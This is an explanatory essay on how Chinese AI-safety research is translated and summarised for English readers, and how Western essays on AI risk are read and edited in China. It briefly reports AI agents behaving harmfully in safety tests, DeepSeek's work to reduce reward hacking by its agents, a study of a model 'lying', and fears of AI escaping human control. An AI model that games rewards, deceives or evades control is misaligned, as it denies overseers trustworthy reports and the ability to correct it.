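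Every couple of months he previews ten recent articles and asks readers which one he should translate next. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* explains that votes from paying subscribers carry extra weight. Payment is voluntary, and everyone receives the same newsletter. The money also goes to contributors. *ChinAI Newsletter*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, puts the number of paid subscribers in the hundreds but gives no figure for total subscribers.

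One of the ten articles readers could vote for in the summer of 2026 was CAICT's latest safety test of AI agents, which found that the agents' content was mostly under control but that they often behaved harmfully in other ways. Ding told readers that CAICT's benchmark was "worth following closely", but the two people who voted in the public comments preferred a piece on companion robots and an essay arguing that American AI companies have become almost sovereign powers.

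Two comments are weak evidence, especially since readers can also vote by email and CAICT's safety work has won the vote at least twice before. But most subscribers will only see the two-sentence preview of a document that loses.

The archive page of Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter*, which lists 12 issues from 9 March to early June 2026, gives a slightly better idea of what readers like. The issue on Anthropic's "dogma" about US-China competition had 68 likes. No other issue had more than 28, and the one on CAICT's safety tests had 15.

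### CSET's translations and Scout

CSET publishes full translations of Chinese plans, regulations and standards for free. Ben Murphy, who manages the work, joined after 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, according to his CSET biography.

CSET also translates documents on request, for free, for the US government, academic institutions and nonprofits. It reserves the right to refuse requests, prioritise some over others, or limit who sees the result, so some translations may not be public. Requesters have to supply a link to the document or upload it somewhere. This works well for an official who has found a Chinese standard and can't read it, but it doesn't help a philosopher who doesn't know that a relevant article exists.

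CSET's data project ETO launched Scout in September 2023 to help people discover documents. Editors screen new articles from a dozen Chinese sources, including CAICT, the Institute of Automation, a business magazine and several technology sites, and CSET's analysts add items from their own reading. A language model drafts a summary of each article the editors select. One editor checks the draft against the original and a second reviews it. ETO still warns that the summaries may contain errors and advises people to cite the original articles instead.

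The list of sources largely determines what Scout's users will find. A CAICT report has a good chance of appearing. TC260 and the law and philosophy journals aren't on the list, so the symposium in which legal scholars debated their draft AI laws could probably have appeared only if a CSET analyst had happened to read it.

Scout's editors also publish collections of their favourite articles. Judging by the dates in ETO's blog feed, they published ten between March and December 2024, seven in all of 2025, and two in the first months of 2026. ETO shut down two of its other tools in March 2026. CSET's *Emerging Technology Observatory* page still listed Scout that June, but Scout's staff seem to be giving it less attention than they used to.

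The titles of the twelve most recent of these collections mention subjects such as chips, fighter jets, space and DeepSeek, but not AI safety. The collections may include some safety articles, though ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026) includes items on tariffs, rockets and chipmaking machines.

### Analysts who summarise

Carnegie's researchers mostly explain Chinese policy instead of translating it. In July 2026 Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies had held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the rules for generative AI. He said the first approvals were essentially licences, but that approvals have since become more like registrations. Nobody could learn this from a translation of the rules, because the change was in how officials applied them. Most readers can't check Sheehan's account against a document and have to trust him,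 which his record makes fairly easy.

A good deal of English-language coverage of Chinese AI moved from one organisation to another when Alex Colville changed jobs. He spent two years covering Chinese AI for the China Media Project, where he wrote a newsletter called China Chatbot, then moved to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) and started AI Under Heaven there in July 2026. In *AI Under Heaven—01*, he says he will cover whatever he thinks is important, particularly how AI serves China's strategies at home and abroad. By November, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, he was writing about the job market, a model's hacking abilities and a state-run internet conference.

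Colville's interest in strategy affects how he summarises safety news. In *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan; Berkeley Investigates Qwen "Lying"* (2026), he reports on an interview Zeng Yi gave to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Zeng said that current safety methods probably won't work on superintelligent AI, and that countries should find a solution together and slow the race to build it. He also recommended following Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Xue Lan made similar points in an article for the same newspaper about international cooperation through Party-approved channels.

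Colville concludes that both men have endorsed the Party's plan for a "China-centric" system of AI governance. The short summary at the end of the item includes only this point, so someone who read just the summary wouldn't know that the Party's main newspaper had printed a call to slow down.

Zeng's call for countries to slow the race is probably the more informative part of the interview. Experts who appear in the *People's Daily* can be expected to praise Xi's initiative, so the praise reveals little about what Zeng thinks. The call is more surprising because innovation is the "first priority" in China's official safety framework. To his credit, Colville reported the call, but his readers could easily miss it.

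### How much one translator can cover

ChinAI published 12 issues in 13 weeks between March and June 2026, a pace of about 48 a year. Two were lists of previews and one looked back over the previous year. That leaves at most nine translations, or about 36 a year.

Ding says any of the ten articles in a list of previews, all from roughly the previous week, would be worth translating in full. If that week was typical, Chinese outlets publish about 520 such articles a year, and he translates about one in fourteen.

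This is a rough estimate. Ding always lists ten articles, so he may include a few weak ones in a slow week and leave out good ones in a busy week. He chooses from sources he already follows, and most of the articles are about companies, chips and jobs, not safety.

Scout suggests a larger gap. Its article identification numbers had passed 5,500 by February 2026, about 29 months after the launch. If each number stands for one article the editors accepted, Scout has added nearly 2,300 a year, and ChinAI's yearly output is under 2% of that. But ETO hasn't said that the numbers work this way, and they may include rejected articles or ones from before the launch. Scout also covers all of science and technology, whereas ChinAI covers only AI.

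Neither estimate includes the academic journals. Documents also vary in length, and nine news articles may take less work than one CAICT report.

### What a policy audience wants

Most of these organisations write for people who work on policy, who mainly want to know what China will do next. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, is unusually open about how this affects its choices. Its translation project, Interpret: China, began in February 2022 with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, according to CSIS's *Interpret* page.

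CSIS considers who wrote and published a document, how widely others cite it, and whether it represents the official line or makes a new argument that might affect policy. It also considers whether the document shows the range of debate in China or is meant to send a signal to people at home or abroad. These are good criteria for someone who wants to understand the Chinese government, but none of them assesses the quality of the argument. A paper by an unknown lecturer in Wuhan that identified a serious flaw in a popular method of controlling AI would do badly on most of them.

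Relations with the United States also affect what the newsletters cover. Concordia AI published four regular briefs between 10 September and 29 October 2026. Three mention talks between China and the United States in the title or subtitle, and the fourth leads with China's new export controls on AI. The talks were newsworthy because there was a summit that autumn. But space in a brief is limited, and the scholars' draft AI laws appear only in a list of other items in the 15 October brief.

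Digests written for busy officials are less useful to other readers. An engineer who wants a better way to test agents needs the details of CAICT's method, and a legal scholar needs the reasoning behind a clause. These digests are most likely to cut those parts.

### Concordia AI's other work

Concordia AI is the main English-language source on Chinese AI safety, and it works with many of the people it reports on. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a page from a Singapore government conference, describes it as a social enterprise, meaning a business with a social purpose. Tse, its founder, has advised leading AI companies and think tanks, according to Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse*. GovAI's *Brian Tse*, an older profile, calls the organisation "Concordia Consulting" and says he wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter.

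The same employees do several of these jobs. *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile published by AIGI, an AI governance programme at Oxford, says she manages Concordia's dealings with the United Nations, the global AI safety summits and unofficial diplomatic dialogues, and also publishes research on AI safety in China. This gives her access that an outside journalist would want, but publishing something unflattering could make her later meetings difficult.

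The newsletter covers Concordia's own work as well as other people's. Of the 12 posts it published from 22 May to 29 October 2026, five announced or reported on Concordia's events, publications or model tests.

Concordia says its platform for monitoring frontier models is an effort to "independently evaluate safety". When DeepSeek commissioned an assessment, Concordia took a fixed fee and gave the company no veto. These are sensible protections for a test, but they don't extend to the newsletter, where staff decide which companies to write about and how favourably. On 15 October 2026 the newsletter covered how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking by its agents, and in November Concordia published the assessment DeepSeek had paid for. The newsletter item may have been fair, but readers should know about a contract like that when they read it.

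Concordia has competing interests. It has reason to be polite to clients and to institutions that give it access. It also sells safety tests, so it benefits when people think the risks are serious. And its international work goes better if foreigners believe China is willing to cooperate on safety, which could lead it to pay more attention to worried scientists than to officials who don't care.

Concordia does publish bad news, including the rise in its risk indices reported in August, but a general finding about many models is easier to publish than a harsh one about a single client. Its most likely bias is in what it chooses to cover, which is hard to detect without reading the Chinese sources. English speakers can partly correct for this by also reading Colville, who is much more suspicious of the Party and has no Chinese clients.

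### What machine translation has changed

A rough translation now costs almost nothing. Sixth Tone's *Did AI Find Murakami's Voice?* (2026) reports that a Chinese literature student used an AI tool to translate Haruki Murakami's new novel into Chinese in four hours for about $2. The article calls the result "near-perfect", though Chinese literary people disagreed about it. This was fiction translated into Chinese, so it isn't direct evidence about translating government documents into English. But a CAICT report is much shorter than most novels, and the cost of a rough English version can't be what stops people from reading it.

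CSET took about fifteen months to translate China's 2024 guidelines on AI standards, and even longer to translate the two draft standards on data. Anyone with the Chinese text could have made a usable machine translation on the first day. CSET's wording is more reliable, and readers can also take its decision to translate a document as a sign that the document matters.

Nobody seems to have published a good test of how often current language models misread Chinese policy documents, so the evidence consists of examples. ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, an issue from early 2024, covers an essay by a professional translator who works from English into Chinese. She gave Google Translate and ChatGPT a sentence saying there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak more slowly. Both produced Chinese that meant there was evidence, with some limits, whereas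 in an academic paper "limited evidence" usually means that the evidence is too weak to support the claim.

Today's models are far better and may well translate that sentence correctly. The example is still useful because the wrong translation read smoothly, so a reader who knew only Chinese would have had no reason to doubt it. A similar mistake in a report on AI risk could turn "we can't rule this out" into "we expect this".

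Other problems would remain even if the model translated every word correctly. In July 2026 Xi endorsed "open source and openness" (开源开放) in a speech. ASPI's newsletter traces the phrase to China's 2017 AI plan, where it seems to cover the sharing of any research or technology that could help China develop AI. Newspapers including the *Wall Street Journal* took Xi to be endorsing open-source AI models. Alibaba's announcement two days after the speech that its next model would be open-source gives their reading some support, but the slogan commits Xi to less than they thought, and a literal translation doesn't show that.

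*Anquan* is similarly hard to translate. DigiChina points out that CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before the present AI safety community had taken shape. Translating the title as "AI safety" would match the dictionary but suggest that CAICT had joined a field that barely existed.

CSET's glossary of more than 15,000 Chinese terms requires a lot of judgement, and Murphy alone decides what goes in. Many Chinese agencies and companies have no official English name, so he has to invent one. He normally uses the official name when there is one, but he writes "Central Propaganda Department" because he considers the official "Central Publicity Department" misleading. ETO's documentation describes many of the translations as tentative and calls Party catchphrases "notoriously difficult" even for experts.

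Someone also has to find the document. ETO's *Introducing Scout* named three obstacles for foreigners in 2023: the huge volume of Chinese writing, unfamiliarity with the main outlets, and the language itself. Machine translation deals with the language, but it helps with the volume only if the reader or a program can obtain the texts and sort them.

AI agents can now do some of this work. A person who knows no Chinese can ask one to search in Chinese, read the results and list the most relevant. But an agent can't read a standard that TC260 hasn't released, and it may fail to open a government site that blocks foreign visitors. It may also treat a slide deck, an academic's draft law and a ministry's regulation as equally official unless the user knows to ask about their status. So people like Ding and Sheehan are still useful, though they will probably spend less time translating.

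### Proposals for systematic translation

In a 2020 paper on cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues proposed more translation. But no one seems to have set up a service that regularly translates Chinese research on AI ethics or safety into English.

Washington policy institutes produce the projects Interpret: China and Scout. Another project, the Center for Strategic Translation, covers Chinese political thought. *Introducing the Center for Strategic Translation*, a post on the blog The Scholar's Stage, argues that translation alone isn't enough for readers who don't know China. The centre therefore adds an essay to each text explaining how authoritative the text is and what its writers wanted, along with a glossary of political slogans. Its first translations came from a 2019 discussion between two Chinese think tanks about changes in the world order.

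Those essays would help with CAICT reports and draft laws, which foreigners often mistake for official policy. But each essay takes an expert's time, so a project that writes one for every document can't cover many.

Translating only titles and abstracts, as the Japanese database JSTChina does for Chinese science journals, would be cheaper and would let readers decide which articles they want in full. At the student's price, translating the abstracts of the 10,733 CNKI results on machine learning in RAND's comparison would cost about $43, assuming a novel is about as long as 500 abstracts. Checking the translations would cost far more, but a reader who is only looking for relevant articles can tolerate some mistakes.

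The harder part would be getting the records in bulk, now that CSET has lost its access to the Chinese journals.

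## How Western essays on AI risk are read in China

Famous Western essays on AI risk can appear in Chinese within a day and reach hundreds of thousands of people. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese sources on four of these essays, each of which predicts superintelligent AI within a few years. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who reads Chinese, did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. AI Frontiers published the study in May 2026.

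Language is a barrier in both directions, but Chinese readers seem to overcome it more easily. This has a lot to do with who wants to read the essays and who makes money from supplying them.

### Four essays and their readers

| Essay | Main idea | Chinese articles | Estimated readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
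| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others | A scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over a million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | Powerful AI brings several kinds of risk, and people can defend against them | Over 20 | Over a million |

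Duff says little about how he found his sources, which range from financial news sites and WeChat accounts to Zhihu, a popular question-and-answer site. Most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The view totals are rough, and someone who read two articles about "AI 2027" would presumably be counted twice.

He thinks the higher numbers for later essays may reflect growing Chinese interest in advanced AI, perhaps since DeepSeek's success in early 2025. But "AI 2027" got more than three times as many articles as "Superintelligence Strategy", although they came out about a month apart. The subject probably matters more than the date. "AI 2027" tells a story about machines taking over, while "Superintelligence Strategy" is a policy paper about deterrence.

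About 85% of the sources took no position on the essay they covered. Duff describes the general pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", which seems a bit generous. A website can summarise an essay without comment because its editors find it convincing, or because the essay is popular and they need something to publish.

Zhihu users were less restrained. One compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front end is already over a cliff. Others called "AI 2027" semi-science fiction or doubted its assumptions about how hard it is to make AI behave as people intend. Many objected that it made China the villain. The Zhihu threads on "AI 2027" drew nearly 200,000 views and those on Amodei's essay nearly 280,000, among the largest audiences in the study.

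All four essays were already famous, and their authors included the head of Anthropic and a former head of Google. The study therefore can't show whether ordinary Western work on AI risk reaches Chinese readers. A fairer comparison with CAICT's reports would track how the Chinese press covers an American technical standard or a British law professor's article. The six articles on "Superintelligence Strategy" suggest that coverage would be modest.

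### What Chinese editors left out

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned it, usually in passing. The share was 60% among sources on "AI 2027" and 18% among those on "The Adolescence of Technology". If each source covered only one essay, the share for the other two must have been about half.

The low figure for Amodei's essay makes sense, because he describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat and warns of an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". An editor can cut those passages and still have a long essay about AI. "AI 2027" is harder to retell without the US-China race, though some people did. AI Era, a technology outlet with a large WeChat account, published a shortened timeline that omitted every event involving China.

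The clearest case is a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay by Wall Street News, a Chinese provider of financial news and data. It omits the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat but keeps the general discussion of how authoritarian governments could misuse AI. A recruitment firm made a smaller change in its own translation, replacing "CCP" with "large state entities".

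Duff suspects that individual writers and editors made these cuts without instructions from the state. He points out that the English originals are freely accessible in China and that some Chinese sources discuss the passages about China openly. He also thinks that many readers care more about new technology than about geopolitics, so an editor might leave the politics out simply to suit their interests.

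The variety of the cuts is better evidence against a central instruction than the open access to the originals, because an instruction would probably have produced more uniform cuts. Censors might reasonably ignore a long English essay while telling Chinese newspapers what to leave out of their summaries. Some bloggers also found their own ways to discuss the forbidden parts of "AI 2027". One called it science fiction and then covered Taiwan and the theft of American models, while another wrote "East Big" (东大) instead of "China".

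Still, people censor themselves because they expect trouble if they don't. The state can shape an article without anyone in government having read it.

### Why the technology press translates them

AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心) produced the best summaries in the study. Each has millions of followers on WeChat, and mainstream sites regularly carry their articles. AI Era summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared and covered "AI 2027" within a day. Its headline for the scenario referred to a doomsday timeline in which humans become "NPCs", background characters in a video game.

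These outlets compete for attention, and predictions by people who have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic attract it, so an outlet has reason to publish them even if it doesn't care about AI safety. "Situational Awareness" got a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had done well. Sina Finance and Xueqiu, a site for investors, covered all four essays, presumably because their readers want to know where American technology is heading. Even the recruitment firm may have regarded its translation as advertising.

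Competition makes the coverage fast but not always careful. Several Chinese articles described the 71-page "AI 2027" report as 76 pages long, so their writers were probably copying from each other. Syndication can make official interest look greater than it is. For example, The Paper, a state media outlet, republished AI Era's article on "AI 2027" with the same omissions.

In the other direction, AI Era has no English-language equivalent. ChinAI relies on voluntary payments, and most other translators rely on universities, think tanks or charitable foundations. An investor in New York may want to know about a new DeepSeek model, but probably won't pay to read a CAICT report on managing AI risk.

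Knowledge of English makes an even bigger difference. Chinese technology journalists and many of their readers can read an American essay as soon as it is online. Far fewer American technology journalists could read a report in Chinese. At least some of the Zhihu users who complained about the treatment of China in "AI 2027" must have known the original, because they were objecting to passages that much of the Chinese press had left out. They don't seem to have relied on a translation, since the only full Chinese version that turned up in the first weeks, credited to Google's Gemini model, had 105 views.

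Duff suggests that AI Era and Synced may influence officials and important employees at Chinese AI companies. He relies partly on Matt Sheehan's research, which describes how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates and bring the ideas into regulation. That's plausible, but view counts don't show who read an article or whether it changed anyone's mind. The most influential people may also have less need for these outlets, because many of them read English.

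### Books and lectures

Western books on AI risk reach China through commercial publishers too. CITIC, a large Chinese publisher, released a translation of *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argues that giving a powerful machine a fixed goal is dangerous because people can't specify everything they care about. He wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore let people correct them.

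Two leading figures at BAAI endorsed the Chinese edition: Huang Tiejun, who co-wrote the 2021 article on strong AI with Gao Wen, and Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman. Zhang also discussed the book with Russell at a major Chinese AI conference. Publishers want well-known names on their books, so an endorsement is weak evidence that someone accepts all of a book's arguments. But both men helped run one of China's main AI laboratories, and before ChatGPT existed they were willing to publicly endorse a book about losing control of machines.

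Less famous work needed more help to reach Chinese readers. Around 2022 Concordia AI organised a series of lectures on alignment, which one of its analysts called the first in China. The speakers included Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were well known in the field but not to the general public. To attract an audience, Concordia translated a number of alignment texts from English into Chinese, evidently because commercial outlets were not translating enough of them. Chinese work is also usually translated into English by organisations that care about the subject.

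### The state media's attack on Amodei

Duff concluded in May 2026 that Chinese coverage of the essays was "not systematically politicized", and that the state lacked its own coherent account of transformative AI. Four months later, state media attacked another essay by Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September.

Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down to allow more time to deal with the dangers. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he hoped the restrictions would first widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

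The next day a commentary in the nationalist newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Beijing Daily reposted the Chinese version on Sina, a large news portal, so the attack was meant for people in China as well as foreigners. The commentary lists Amodei's demands on chips, stolen model weights and "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. It also acknowledges that losing control of AI is a problem for all humanity, and argues that shutting China out would make this more likely.

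China Daily, a state newspaper published in English, followed on 14 September with an editorial that called Sam Altman and Elon Musk's support for Amodei a "coordinated play", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The editorial alleged three aims, which Tom's Hardware quotes in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*: to hold China back, win favourable policies in Washington and keep investors enthusiastic. Because the editorial was written for foreigners, it is weak evidence of what most Chinese readers saw.

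Global Times also interviewed experts, in a report that People's Daily republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao Qian, a vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, said Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who used to work with Amodei, argued that AI companies become more valuable when people believe their technology will decide the fate of nations. But he also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

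Anthropic benefits from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, and Chinese readers have good reason to notice. But we can't tell from Amodei's motives whether AI is dangerous, and none of these critics shows that he is wrong about that. Qi (2026) went further two days later in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. The experts in that article see an attempt to contain China both in Amodei's call to slow down and in American politicians' refusal to do so. It's hard to think of an American position that wouldn't count as evidence of containment if both of these do.

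The objection to the plan itself is stronger. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KPBS that, from Beijing's perspective, it is unclear what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. If China expects to fall further behind during a slowdown, it has a reason not to join one.

The Chinese response to Amodei's September essay shows that Duff's conclusion was too broad, or at least that it didn't hold for long. The foreign ministry and two state newspapers gave much the same account of the essay within two days. His January essay had also been hostile to the Party, and he was already a prominent supporter of chip export controls, yet AI Era called him "gentle and elegant". The main difference was probably that his September proposal could affect policy. Altman and Musk had endorsed it, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping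 were due to meet on 24 September.

In January, many commercial outlets reported Amodei's warnings about AI but left out what he said about China. In September, the commentary in the state-run Global Times did the reverse, concentrating on his remarks about China and giving the dangers of AI about a sentence. Someone who followed only the Chinese press could have read about both essays without seeing how the two subjects fit together in his argument. There doesn't seem to be a count of how the technology press covered the September essay, so its coverage may have been much like January's.

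Officials continued to discuss the risk itself despite the attack on Amodei. In its new framework, released on the same day as the China Daily editorial, TC260 warned about AI that improves itself. On 15 September the foreign ministry called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

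On 30 September Zeng Yi wrote about superintelligence in *Study Times*, a Central Party School newspaper for Party officials. Colville reports that Zeng explained catastrophic risks that foreign researchers had been discussing since at least 2016, and mentioned the trouble OpenAI and Anthropic have had controlling their agents. Zeng said that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligent AI without being able to guarantee control over it. He warned that if countries keep putting competition before governance, an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl is only a matter of time.

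He also advised against putting AI into every part of human life, although the government is pushing to get it into every industry, according to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Colville thinks many of these ideas will be new to the officials who read the paper.
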